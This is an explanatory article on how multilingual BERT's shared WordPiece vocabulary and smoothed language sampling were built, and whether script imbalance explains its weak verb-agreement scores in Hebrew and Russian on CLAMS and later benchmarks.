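# Script imbalance and the shared vocabulary of multilingual BERT as an explanation for weak results in non-Latin-script languages

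## How multilingual BERT's vocabulary and training text were put together

Multilingual BERT (mBERT) is a language model that Google released in November 2018. Google trained it on the Wikipedias of about a hundred languages and gave it a single shared vocabulary, a fixed list of words and word fragments used for all of them. Newer models have since overtaken it, but for a few years it was a common starting point for research on many languages at once. In 2020 Aaron Mueller and colleagues found that it handled verb agreement (the match between a verb and its subject, as in "the dogs bark") poorly in Hebrew and Russian. They suspected that the cause was the shared vocabulary and the training text, both mostly in Latin script, and thought that Google's attempt to rebalance the languages had not fixed the problem. Google used the same short formula to set the mix of languages in both the vocabulary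 and the training text.

### Masked-word prediction and fine-tuning

mBERT is a multilingual version of an English model called BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, described the original, a transformer: a stack of similar layers, in each of which the representation of every position in a text takes in information from the other positions. The smaller of their two sizes has 12 layers and represents each position as a list of 768 numbers.

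The main training task is masked-word prediction. The data-preparation software picks 15% of the positions in a passage at random, and the network predicts what was there from the text on both sides. *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), the notes to Google's BERT code, gives the example of a man who went to the *blank* and bought a *blank* of milk, where the answers are "store" and "gallon". For each blank, the network assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct entry. A special mask symbol fills the chosen position only 80% of the time. A random entry fills it 10% of the time, and the original stays in the other 10%. Devlin and colleagues did this because the mask symbol never appears after training, and they did not want the network to depend on it. They also trained BERT on a second, easier task, predicting whether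 one sentence followed another in the source text.

BERT is trained to fill in hidden vocabulary entries, which are often only parts of words. In another of Google's examples, the vocabulary splits the name "Philammon" into three fragments, and the software may hide the middle one while "phil" and "mon" stay visible. In May 2019 Google released English models trained with whole words hidden at a time, because it considered the original task too easy for split words. mBERT came out before that change, so in a language whose words are mostly split into several fragments, a fair part of its training presumably went into completing words from their visible fragments, which teaches less about the rest of the sentence.

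After this pretraining, a user fine-tunes the model by adding one small output layer, with 768 weights for each label in the task, and continuing to train the whole network on labelled examples. Starting from the same pretrained model, Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results in an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors.

### One network for 104 languages

Google trained the English model on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. It trained the multilingual model only on Wikipedia, using the full text of the hundred or so largest editions without user and discussion pages. The first release, on 3 November 2018, covered 102 languages, lowercased all text and stripped accents. Twenty days later, Google replaced it with a "cased" version that leaves the input unchanged and adds Thai and Mongolian, for 104 languages. Google recommends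 the cased version especially for non-Latin alphabets, and researchers usually mean this version when they refer to mBERT.

*How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) describes a model with the same 12-layer design as English BERT, no marker for the input language, and no mechanism that pushes translations towards similar representations. Google left out the marker so that a user could fine-tune the model on labelled examples in one language and then apply it to another. The model therefore has to infer the language from the word pieces alone. For example, "die" is a German article and an English verb, but it has one vocabulary entry and one starting vector, so the model has to use the surrounding text to tell the two words apart.

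Hebrew is the only language on Google's list that uses the Hebrew script, so a single Hebrew letter is enough to identify it. Russian shares Cyrillic with about a dozen other languages on the list, including Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Tatar and Mongolian. Treating "non-Latin" as a single condition ignores this difference.

### How WordPiece chooses its entries

The vocabulary was produced with WordPiece, a method Google first developed to segment Japanese and Korean for speech recognition. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) applied it to translation in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. They define the aim as finding, for a given body of text and a number *D*, the *D* word pieces that split the text into the fewest pieces overall. Frequent words get their own entries, and rarer words are split into fragments.

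Wu and colleagues had already used one vocabulary for both the source and target languages in translation, so that a name would be split into the same pieces in both and the system could copy it. A vocabulary of 8,000 to 32,000 pieces was enough for every language pair they tried. English BERT has 30,000 pieces. mBERT has about four times as many for 104 languages, or about 1,150 per language if the pieces were divided evenly and none were shared.

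Nobody outside Google can rerun the selection exactly, because Google did not release the code that built BERT's vocabularies, which relied on its internal libraries. The closest public account is TensorFlow's *Subword tokenizers*, a guide to Google's own machine-learning software, whose vocabulary generator follows BERT's method. It works downwards from whole words:

1. Count how often each word occurs in the text.
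2. List every substring of every word and credit it with that word's count. Substrings from the start of a word and substrings from further in have separate tallies.
3. Go through the substrings from longest to shortest and keep each one whose count exceeds a threshold *T*. On keeping one, subtract its count from all of its prefixes.
4. Repeat the process a few times, now considering only substrings that begin where the current vocabulary would actually cut a word.
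5. Search for the value of *T* that yields a list of the desired size, starting afresh for each value.

The subtraction in step 3 prevents double counting. Suppose "human" occurs 113 times, "humas" occurs 3 times, and the threshold is 100. The fragment "huma" starts with a count of 116, which is above the threshold. But once "human" has its own entry, its 113 occurrences are subtracted from the count for "huma", which drops out with only the 3 from "humas" left. Step 4 deals with similar surplus fragments from the ends of words, such as "uman", which would otherwise stay in the vocabulary even though no word uses it.

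An older variant works from the bottom up, starting with single characters and merging adjacent pieces until the vocabulary is full. It has the same goal, and both procedures use only frequency, not information about stems, endings or languages.

WordPiece needs text that is already divided into words, which it then splits into smaller pieces, but Chinese does not put spaces between words. Google therefore added a space on either side of every Chinese character, so mBERT reads Chinese one character at a time. Korean Hangul and the Japanese syllabaries go through WordPiece like other scripts.

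### How WordPiece cuts a word

Once the vocabulary is fixed, the tokenizer splits each word by taking the longest entry that matches its beginning, removing it, and repeating with the remainder until nothing is left (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*). Entries that can only continue a word are marked with `##`, so "johanson" may become `johan` and `##son`. `son` and `##son` are unrelated entries in the vocabulary.

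Judit Ács worked through a harder case in *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* (2019), the Hungarian verb form "Elvégezhetitek" (roughly "you may carry it out", addressed to several people). The algorithm looks for all fourteen letters in the vocabulary, then the first thirteen, and so on until it finds `El`. It then repeats the search on "végezhetitek", where the longest match is `##vé`. The remaining steps give `##ge`, `##zhet`, `##ite` and `##k`, for six pieces in all.

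A grammarian would split the same word into four parts, El-végez-het-itek: a prefix, the verb stem, a suffix for "may", and an ending that shows the subject is a plural "you". mBERT's tokenizer keeps only the prefix intact. It splits the stem across three pieces, the last of which also contains the suffix, and splits the ending into `##ite` and `##k`. The algorithm takes the longest match available at each step, without looking ahead or going back, so it takes `##ite` and leaves the "k" as a separate piece.

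If no entry matches at some point, the whole word becomes a single "unknown" token, even if earlier parts matched. Song and colleagues show this with a toy vocabulary that contains `a`, `##b`, `##c` and `##dz`. The string "abcdz" splits into four pieces, but "abcd" becomes unknown because no entry covers the final "d" on its own. This rarely happens with mBERT because its vocabulary includes single characters, so a word becomes unknown only if it contains a character that the vocabulary lacks.

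Ács uses *fertility*, a measure from statistical machine translation, for the average number of word pieces per word in a language. "Elvégezhetitek" has a fertility of 6, and a language in which every word had its own vocabulary entry would have a fertility of 1. She ran the cased model's tokenizer over grammatically annotated texts in 54 of the model's languages and found averages from 1.16 for Galician to 2.85 for Telugu. In Tamil, two-thirds of all pieces were continuations, marked with `##`, compared with 13% in English.

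These fertility figures are hard to compare across languages because the annotated collections define words differently. The Japanese ones count inflections as separate words, which lowers fertility, while the Korean ones do not. Some collections are also tiny, down to 55 sentences for Tagalog. A language can have high fertility because its words are long and heavily inflected, because it got few entries in the vocabulary, or both, and fertility alone does not distinguish these causes.

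### How large the vocabulary is

Google gives the vocabulary size as 110,000 word pieces. So do the descriptions on Hugging Face, the site from which most people download the model, in both *BERT multilingual base model (uncased)* and *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*. Ács counted the entries in the cased vocabulary and found 119,547. The rounder number looks like a leftover from the first release. Hugging Face's description of the cased model also wrongly says that the training text was lowercased, although it earlier calls the model case sensitive.

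Ács found that 106 of those entries are reserved symbols and placeholders. Another 19,994, about a sixth of the list, are single characters needed to cover the many writing systems. Each of the 9,997 characters appears twice, once to begin a word and once to continue it. The remaining 99,400 or so entries are longer pieces, most of them in Latin script.

The vocabulary table also makes up more than half of mBERT's parameters. Google lists the model at 110 million parameters, the same as English BERT, but the documentation of *bert-base-5lang-cased*, a cut-down version, puts it at 178 million. The second figure fits the size of the vocabulary better. Each entry needs 768 weights, so mBERT's 119,547 entries take about 92 million, against 23 million for English BERT's 30,000, and adding the difference to 110 million gives almost exactly 178 million. The cut-down version drops the entries that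 its five languages do not need, which reduces it to 124 million parameters, and its representations for those languages remain identical to mBERT's.

### How Google weighted the languages

Wikipedias differ enormously in size. If Google had sampled text in proportion to size, English would have far outweighed the small languages. Google worried that the network would then under-represent those languages, because it assumed that languages compete to some extent for a network's limited capacity. If Google had instead sampled every language equally, the model would have gone over a tiny Wikipedia thousands of times and started to memorise its text instead of learning the language.

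Google settled on a compromise. Let $p(L)$ be the share of language $L$ in all the Wikipedia text put together. Google raised each share to a power $S$, the smoothing exponent, and rescaled the results so that they again add up to one:

$$q(L) = \frac{p(L)^S}{\sum_{L'} p(L')^S}, \qquad S = 0.7$$

Training then drew text from each language with probability $q(L)$. An exponent of 1 would leave the shares alone, and an exponent of 0 would make all languages equal. In between, the rule shrinks every ratio between two languages, since

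$$\frac{q(A)}{q(B)} = \left(\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\right)^{S}$$

In Google's example, English has 1,000 times as much text as Icelandic before smoothing and 100 times as much after. With $S = 0.7$, the ratio after smoothing is about 126.

By the same algebra, the model trains on each Icelandic sentence $1000^{1-S}$ times as often as each English sentence, which is about 8 times at $S = 0.7$ and would be 1,000 times at $S = 0$. A lower exponent was possible, but it would have increased the repetition of text from the smallest Wikipedias.

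Google applied the same weights to the word counts from which it built the vocabulary. Small languages therefore got more entries than raw counts would have given them, though still far fewer than English. If an English word and an Icelandic word are equally common in their own Wikipedias, the English word has 1,000 times the raw count and 126 times the weighted count. To clear the same threshold, the Icelandic word would have to be 126 times as frequent in Icelandic as the English word is in English. Heavy inflection makes this harder still, because it splits a verb's occurrences among many forms, which WordPiece counts separately.

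Because the same exponent weighted languages in both the training text and the building of the vocabulary, a language with little text in mBERT's training also tends to have few word pieces. A weak score in such a language is therefore hard to attribute to either shortage alone. To separate the two, researchers need models that vary one while holding the other fixed.

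## The agreement test on which Hebrew and Russian scored poorly

The idea that mBERT's vocabulary and training mix explained its weak results in languages outside the Latin script began as a remark about one table of scores. In *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks trained to predict words learn grammar equally well in different languages, since most earlier evidence came from English. They built a test of verb agreement in English, French, German, Hebrew and Russian, called CLAMS (Cross-Linguistic Assessment of Models on Syntax), and ran it on mBERT and several smaller networks that they trained themselves.

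### How CLAMS works

Each item is a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one word, such as "the author laughs" and "the author laugh". A model gets the item right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5.

The sentences come from small grammars, each with a template containing slots, a list of words for every slot, and an instruction for which slot to vary. For example, the software combines "je" with four forms of the French verb "penser" to generate "je pense" as the correct sentence and "je penses", "je pensons" and "je pensez" as the wrong ones. The actual test compared only third-person singular with third-person plural forms. Native or fluent speakers with training in linguistics wrote the grammars, though a non-native speaker wrote the German one and native speakers then checked it. The words are mostly translations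 from an English set that Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen published in 2018, so the sentences are about authors, farmers and senators who laugh, swim and admire each other. Such sentences are unlikely to occur in Wikipedia and contain few accidental clues to the right verb form.

The test covers seven constructions. In simple agreement, the verb is right next to its subject, as in the Russian "vrachi govoryat" ("the doctors speak"), where the wrong version has the singular "govorit". Two more join a second verb to the first, either directly or after a longer phrase. The remaining four add a second noun that can mislead the model. In "the farmer that the parents love swims", the subject of "swims" is "farmer", but the plural "parents" is closer to the verb. A model that matches each verb to the nearest noun will choose "swim".

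mBERT does not assign a probability to a whole sentence, so Mueller and colleagues borrowed a method that Yoav Goldberg had used on English BERT. They replaced the verb with the mask symbol and checked which of the two forms mBERT rated as more probable in that position. One mask stands for one word piece, so the method works only when both forms of the verb have their own entries in the vocabulary. If either form was missing, they skipped the pair.

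### mBERT's scores

| Construction, with the two verb forms in English | English | French | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement: the author *laughs/laugh* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Short coordination: the senator smiles and *laughs/laugh* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Long coordination: as above, but with a longer first phrase ("writes in a journal every day") before *likes/like* | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.73 | none |
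| Across a subject relative clause: the officers that love the skater *smile/smiles* | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Within an object relative clause: the farmer that the parents *love/loves* swims | 0.83 | none | none | none | none |
| Across an object relative clause: the farmer that the parents love *swims/swim* | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Across a prepositional phrase: the farmer near the parents *smiles/smile* | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
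| Mean of the five constructions with a score in every language | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

"None" means that mBERT's vocabulary lacked a complete pair of verb forms for that construction.

The simple agreement results were surprising. "The author laughs" is syntactically simple, yet mBERT chose the wrong form in about a third of the Hebrew and Russian pairs. Hebrew and Russian also had much lower mean scores than the three languages in Latin script.

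French does not fit this pattern, however. It uses the Latin script and has one of the largest Wikipedias, yet on two of the five comparable constructions it did no better than Hebrew and Russian, the two supposedly disadvantaged languages. It scored 0.57 across subject relative clauses, below both, and 0.57 across prepositional phrases, below Hebrew and level with Russian.

In a single paragraph, Mueller and colleagues suggested that mBERT's shared vocabulary and mostly Latin-script training text may explain the low scores. They added that most of the largest Wikipedias are in Latin script, which Google's reweighting did not change. They did not test this explanation, for instance by training a model with a different vocabulary, or say whether they thought the shortage of word pieces or of text mattered more. At the end of the paper they suggested that further training on Hebrew and Russian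 text might close some of the gap, which would make sense if text was the main problem. They also noticed that mBERT's scores fell as a language's word structure became more complex, and they suspected the limited vocabulary here too.

### How few verbs the scores rest on

Skipping pairs whose verbs were missing from the model's vocabulary removed most of the test in both languages. For simple agreement, Mueller and colleagues could score 20 of their 140 Hebrew pairs and 80 of their 280 Russian pairs. Across all seven constructions, they could score about a tenth of the Hebrew pairs and a fifth of the Russian ones.

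Hebrew's score of 0.70 on 20 pairs means 14 right answers. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.48, which is no better than guessing, to about 0.85. Russian's 52 right answers out of 80 give an interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.75 under the same assumption. German's 0.95 lies outside both intervals, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it could account for much of it.

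The pairs are not independent. Exactly one pair in seven survived in Hebrew and French, and exactly two in seven in Russian, across simple agreement, short coordination, prepositional phrases and both constructions that cross a relative clause. Most likely, each grammar used seven verbs, and mBERT's vocabulary contained both forms of one Hebrew verb, one French verb and two Russian verbs. The 1,600 Hebrew pairs for each kind of relative clause would then all use the same verb, so the larger number would add little certainty.

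Relying on a single verb is risky because its singular and plural forms are rarely equally common. If the singular is much more frequent in the training text, mBERT may favour it whatever the subject is, and get most singular subjects right and many plural ones wrong. Its score would then partly reflect the difference in frequency between the two forms. This could easily explain the odd French results, which were perfect on two constructions and close to chance on two others.

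Mueller and colleagues skipped any pair in which either verb form lacked a whole entry in mBERT's vocabulary, so missing verbs cannot have lowered the Hebrew and Russian scores directly. If anything, skipping these pairs should have raised the scores, because WordPiece gives whole entries to frequent words, which mBERT had seen most often. The vocabulary could still have lowered the scores indirectly. For example, the tokenizer may have split the subject nouns into pieces, or mBERT may have learned less about agreement in general because most verbs in its Hebrew training text were split.

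Coverage of the test verbs does not follow script either. For simple agreement, mBERT's vocabulary allowed Mueller and colleagues to score 100 of 140 German pairs and 80 of 140 English pairs, but only 40 of 280 French pairs, half the Russian proportion. They called the low French figure surprising and attributed it to the tokenizer splitting many common French words. French still averaged 0.80 against 0.68 for Russian, so the share of verbs with whole entries in the vocabulary is a poor predictor of the score.

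The quality of the sentences is another problem, at least in Russian. In *RuBLiMP*, Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024) examined 50 Russian pairs by hand and found 60% of them plausible. Another 20% made little sense, such as one about doctors whom the leaders want and who are big. In 15%, the pair did not isolate agreement, because the supposedly correct sentence was itself odd or the wrong one contained more than one error. The remaining 5% were repetitive or broke off. The researchers attributed most of these problems to translating an English word list without checking the results in context. The 40,100 grammatical Russian sentences contain only 126 distinct words and punctuation marks. Awkward sentences give a model fewer useful cues, so a model that does poorly on them may still have learned agreement.

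Small details of the test materials also affect scores. Mueller and colleagues found that capitalising the first letter of each sentence raised their English-only network's average by 0.06, and its average across subject relative clauses by 0.24, but slightly lowered the German-only network's average. They did not repeat this with mBERT. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) introduced a replacement for CLAMS that controls for word frequency in the training text, after some CLAMS pairs were found to contain words absent from the training text of the small models being tested. Scores rose on the new version, which covers English, French and German but not Hebrew or Russian.

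### Five languages with equal shares

The same paper contains a more controlled comparison than the mBERT table. Mueller and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence from left to right and predicts each next word. They trained one network per language on about 80 million words of that language's Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of its 50,000 most common words. They trained another on all five collections together, with the five word lists joined into one. The vocabularies contained only whole words. Every language therefore had the same amount of text and the same number of vocabulary entries, which removes the imbalance they suspected in mBERT.

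| Average accuracy over the seven constructions | English | French | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network for one language | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Network for all five | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Loss | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

These are averages over five training runs from different random starting points. They cover all the verbs because the team chose words that were in the networks' vocabularies.

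The first row rules out the possibility that mBERT scored poorly because Hebrew and Russian agreement is harder to learn. When networks were trained on the same amount of text in each language, the Hebrew and Russian ones scored higher than the English and French ones. On simple agreement they scored 0.95 and 0.91, compared with mBERT's 0.70 and 0.65, even though mBERT is a much larger network and its input also included the text after the verb.

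The losses in the last row are a case of interference, a decline in one language because the network also learns others. Every language declined, even though the shared network saw five times as much text in total. German lost as much as Russian and more than Hebrew, so the losses did not follow script. They were also uneven within languages. Russian simple agreement fell from 0.91 to 0.75, while Hebrew simple agreement went from 0.95 to 0.96. The shared network had no more internal capacity than the single-language ones, and its settings came from earlier work on English, so Mueller and colleagues allowed that a larger network might have lost less. The test also covered only five languages, whereas multilingual BERT was trained on 104.

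On the five constructions where mBERT has a score in every language, the shared LSTM averaged 0.85 in German, 0.82 in Hebrew, and 0.74 in each of the other three languages. With equal shares of text and word pieces, Hebrew ranked second and English did no better than Russian, whereas in mBERT English ranked first and Hebrew and Russian last. The two networks differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the change in ranking suggests that something in mBERT's mix of languages mattered. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the word pieces, because it equalised both.

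Interference alone had little effect on mBERT's English. On ten English agreement constructions, mBERT averaged 0.87 and English BERT 0.89. mBERT did better on some, such as agreement across a prepositional phrase (0.92 against 0.85), and clearly worse when the sentence omitted "that", as in "the farmer the parents love swims" (0.64 against 0.86). The two models' test sentences differed slightly because mBERT's vocabulary lacked more of the verbs. The paper does not compare mBERT with a monolingual BERT in Hebrew or Russian, where the comparison would have been most informative.

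### Other measurements of the same model

If mBERT's weakness in Hebrew and Russian is real, it should survive a change of scoring method. In Russian it does not. Taktasheva and colleagues ran mBERT on CLAMS again, but scored whole sentences instead of single verbs. They masked each word piece $x_i$ of a sentence $s$ in turn, took the probability that mBERT gave to the right piece from the rest of the sentence, and combined the results into what they call pseudo-perplexity:

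$$\mathrm{PPPL}(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i}\log P(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\right)$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of pieces, and the sentence with the lower value counts as the model's choice. This method can handle verbs that the tokenizer splits, so it does not need to discard most of the test.

| mBERT on CLAMS agreement | English | French | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
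| Masked verb, mean of five constructions (2020) | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Whole sentence, all constructions (2024) | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Russian rises almost to the level of German, and English falls to the level of Hebrew. Part of the English drop comes from harder constructions without "that", which the other languages lack, but the masked-verb score was 0.87 even with those included. Only Hebrew scores poorly under both methods.

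Whole-sentence scoring is also biased. When the tokenizer splits a verb, mBERT predicts each fragment while the others remain visible, which is often easy, and the formula then divides by a larger number of pieces. The form with more fragments can therefore score higher for reasons unrelated to grammar, so it is hard to say which row is more accurate. Changing the scoring method moves the result by 15 points in Russian and by 20 or more in English, which makes the test a weak basis for ranking languages, let alone for explaining the ranking by script.

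Taktasheva and colleagues also built a better Russian test. RuBLiMP has 45,000 minimal pairs in 45 types, and its correct sentences come from Wikipedia, news and books. The team used rules to alter one feature of each sentence and discarded sentences that were probably in the training data of any of the 25 models tested. Trained annotators judged 94% of a sample of pairs valid. On subject-predicate agreement, mBERT scored 80.4% in Russian and 80.3% on the corresponding part of BLiMP, an English collection. The two collections are not matched in difficulty, but these scores show no sign of a large disadvantage for Russian relative to English.

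mBERT was still weak in absolute terms. Native speakers scored 98.5% on the same Russian agreement pairs. The smaller version of ruBERT, which has about as many parameters as mBERT and learned from Russian text only, averaged about 91%. A Russian-only model thus had an advantage of some 11 points, which could come from its vocabulary, from its greater supply of Russian text or from the absence of other languages.

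An earlier study, *Does BERT agree?* (Bacon and Regier, 2019), reported more favorable results for mBERT. It tested agreement in 26 languages on nearly a million examples from annotated natural text, including 144,458 in Russian and 10,809 in Hebrew, using English BERT for English and mBERT for the rest. Each test masked a noun and kept the verb, adjective or determiner that agrees with it. It then compared the average probability of all the nouns and pronouns with the right grammatical features against the average for those with the wrong ones. Each example involved 1,468 candidate words on average, while CLAMS compares two, so one unusual word could not decide the outcome. The models were right in 94.3% of cases overall, above 90% in most languages and above 60% in all of them.

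Bacon and Regier acknowledged that this test was easier in one respect, because several words in a natural sentence often carry the same information. After they masked a French noun, for instance, the article before it could still show whether the noun was plural. They also warned against ranking the languages, because the examples in one language might be harder than those in another. Still, the average suggests that mBERT had learned agreement reasonably well in many languages when a sentence contained plenty of clues. The two-word sentences in CLAMS contain almost none, which may be one reason "the doctors speak" proved harder in Hebrew and Russian than the longer "the doctors swim and speak".

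### How newer models score

Researchers still use CLAMS, though not always for Hebrew and Russian. Binyamin and Sulem (2026), for example, used its English and French parts to evaluate small models in *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*. The most useful recent test for Hebrew and Russian is *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025), which covers 101 languages.

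Their software searches grammatically annotated sentences for a subject and its verb. It checks the annotated text to see whether changing the verb's number, person or gender would break a rule, and if so, it swaps in the wrong form. In Turkish, for example, only 16% of plural subjects that came before their verb had a plural verb, so a singular verb there is not a mistake and the software leaves such sentences out. This produced 128,321 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, including 2,330 in Hebrew and 8,832 in Russian. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher total probability.

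Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models, but not mBERT. They also tested Goldfish, a set of small models each trained on one language. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the two large multilingual models with the best overall averages, and for Goldfish.

| Language | Pairs | Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (27 billion) | Goldfish (125 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 770 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 96.4 |
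| French | 2,548 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| German | 2,298 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
| Russian | 8,832 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 94.5 |
| Hebrew | 2,330 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 85.9 |

In the large models, Russian is now within a point of the Latin-script languages, but Hebrew trails by eight or nine. Script is unlikely to be the reason, since Llama 3 reached 99.3% in both Hindi and Greek, whose scripts are also used by few or no other large languages, and only 86.7% in Estonian, which uses the Latin script. Hebrew is also the weakest of the five for Goldfish, whose Hebrew model is monolingual. Either agreement in written Hebrew is harder to learn from text, or the Hebrew pairs contain more errors than the others. The second explanation is plausible because Jumelet and colleagues had the resources for only spot checks, and only in some languages.

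*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP fairly simple because the small Goldfish models average 95.8% on European languages. Hebrew was also harder than Russian in the 2024 rerun of CLAMS. The best of 17 multilingual models reached 75.7% in Hebrew, and several that did well in Russian, including Mistral and two sizes of Llama, scored between 53% and 57% in Hebrew.

In MultiBLiMP, Jumelet and colleagues also looked for what predicted how strongly each model favoured the correct sentence. Models were more likely to favour the wrong sentence when the correct verb form had more word pieces than the wrong one. They took this as support for the view that a language's share of the vocabulary drives its performance. Another, simpler cause is that each additional piece multiplies the sentence's probability by another number below one, which puts longer forms at a disadvantage. The effect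 was similar in the Goldfish models, so it does not depend on sharing a vocabulary with other languages.

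## The case for script and a shared vocabulary as the cause

The explanation that Mueller and colleagues proposed depends on more steps than they spelled out. It starts with the fact that Latin script dominates mBERT's vocabulary and training text. Languages that write words with the same letters train each other's word pieces, while Hebrew, alone in its script, gets no such help. A language whose pieces are few, short and rarely trained should then have poorer representations of its words, and the model should be worse at matching its verbs to their subjects. The evidence for the early steps is good, but there is much less evidence for the last one.

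### How pieces and text divide among scripts

Ács sorted the 119,547 entries of mBERT's vocabulary by the Unicode ranges of their characters. Her largest groups, and a few small ones, were:

| Script | Entries | Share of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 93,495 | 78.2% |
| Chinese characters and Japanese kana | 14,932 | 12.5% |
| Cyrillic | 13,782 | 11.5% |
| Indian scripts | 6,545 | 5.5% |
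| Arabic | 4,873 | 4.1% |
| Korean Hangul | 3,273 | 2.7% |
| Hebrew | 2,482 | 2.1% |
| Greek | 1,566 | 1.3% |
| Armenian | 1,236 | 1.0% |
| Georgian | 705 | 0.6% |
| Thai | 370 | 0.3% |

These rows add up to about 143,000, some 24,000 more than the vocabulary contains. Ács's categories overlap by design, but Latin and Cyrillic letters have separate Unicode ranges, so no piece should count as both. The excess is probably in the Latin row, possibly because the `##` marker on continuation pieces is made of ASCII characters, a set that also includes the unaccented Latin letters. If the other rows are right, Latin pieces make up at most about 60% of the vocabulary. Even at that share, there are roughly five Latin pieces for every Cyrillic one and 28 for every Hebrew one.

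The training text is also unevenly distributed across languages. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, puts the raw text at 15.5 gigabytes for English and as little as 10 megabytes for Yoruba. Google's smoothing exponent of 0.7 reduces that ratio from 1,550 to about 170. Yoruba uses the Latin script, so a shortage of text also affects some Latin-script languages. The script explanation requires only that most of the largest Wikipedias be in Latin script, which is true.

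### How shared letters multiply the training of a piece

The word "hotel" has the same spelling in English, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Danish, Hungarian and Polish. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, contrasted it with the Korean 호텔, which no other language spells that way because no other language uses the Korean script. In mBERT, the Latin spelling gains twice from this. If $f_L(w)$ is the frequency of a piece $w$ in the text of language $L$, and $q(L)$ is the language's share after smoothing, then the weighted count of the piece is proportional to

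$$c(w) \propto \sum_{L} q(L)\, f_L(w)$$

This sum determines whether the piece is frequent enough to enter the vocabulary and, if it is, how often it appears in training. At least eight languages contribute to the sum for "hotel", while only one contributes for a Hebrew word. If all eight had Hebrew's share of the text and used the word equally often, the Latin spelling would have eight times the count of its Hebrew equivalent. Several have much larger Wikipedias than Hebrew, so the real gap is wider.

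This advantage is greatest for names and international words, and it is less clear that it helps with grammar. The final "s" that marks a singular verb in English marks plural nouns in Spanish, so a shared `##s` receives more training but has conflicting uses. Overlap experiments test this directly by varying how many pieces two languages share.

### From short pieces to poorer representations

Suppose a vocabulary lacks the whole forms of the verb "write" in English, Russian and Hebrew. How well the tokenizer can cut them depends on how each language builds its verbs:

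- English "writes" can split into `write` and `##s`, which leaves the stem intact and puts the marker of the singular in a piece of its own.
- Russian "pishet" ("writes") and "pishut" ("they write") share the stem "pish", so a good cut would again isolate the endings. However, if the vocabulary contains `pishe`, the tokenizer will take that longer match and leave a stray `##t`, so that part of the ending disappears into the stem.
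- Hebrew builds its verbs on root consonants and puts other letters between them. In Latin letters, the written form for "wrote" is *ktb* and the form for "writes" is *kwtb*. A word piece is an unbroken string, so no single piece can cover the root in both.

Verbs with whole entries in mBERT's vocabulary escape the problem altogether.

Mueller and colleagues themselves argued that splitting words into pieces would help little in a language like Hebrew. This applies more to recognising the verb than its number, because the Hebrew present-tense plural does add an ending (*kwtbym*). A vocabulary dominated by other languages makes the problem worse. Bassani, Søgaard and Deoskar (2021) argued in *Clustering Monolingual Vocabularies to Improve Cross-Lingual Generalization* that a shared tokenizer penalises outlier languages because it segments their words using statistics from languages with more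 text. A fragment that occurs in thousands of unrelated words also carries little meaning by itself, so the network has to use some of its layers to reassemble the word.

The best evidence for this last step in the 2020 paper is that mBERT and Mueller and colleagues' single-language networks showed opposite trends on CLAMS. In the single-language networks, whose vocabularies held only whole words, accuracy tended to rise with the complexity of a language's word structure (a rank correlation of 0.4, or 1.0 without German). In mBERT, it tended to fall (a correlation of −0.9). This would be expected if rich word endings help a network whose input is whole words and hurt one whose input is word fragments. But the comparison covers only five languages, which also differ in how much text mBERT was trained on.

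### Three claims inside the explanation

Weak results in a non-Latin script could come from too few vocabulary pieces for the script, no pieces shared with other languages, or too little training text in the script. Writers often conflate these explanations, but each would need a different remedy, and any one could be wrong while the others are right.

| Claim | What should raise the language's scores | What would count against it |
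|---|---|---|
| The language has too few word pieces | A dedicated vocabulary, with the same training text | Languages with many usable pieces doing no better than languages with few |
| The language shares its pieces with no other | Transliteration into a script that other languages use | Greek or Korean doing as well as Latin-script languages with equally large Wikipedias |
| The script has too little text | More text in that script, with the same vocabulary | Small Latin-script Wikipedias doing as badly as equally small ones in other scripts |

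Hebrew has all three shortages, so its low scores don't show which of them matter. Russian is more informative because it shares its script with other languages and has a large Wikipedia.

mBERT's vocabulary has 5.5 times as many Cyrillic pieces as Hebrew ones, yet the model averaged 0.68 on CLAMS in both Russian and Hebrew. At face value, this counts against the claims about the number of pieces and about sharing, since Russian has the advantage on both.

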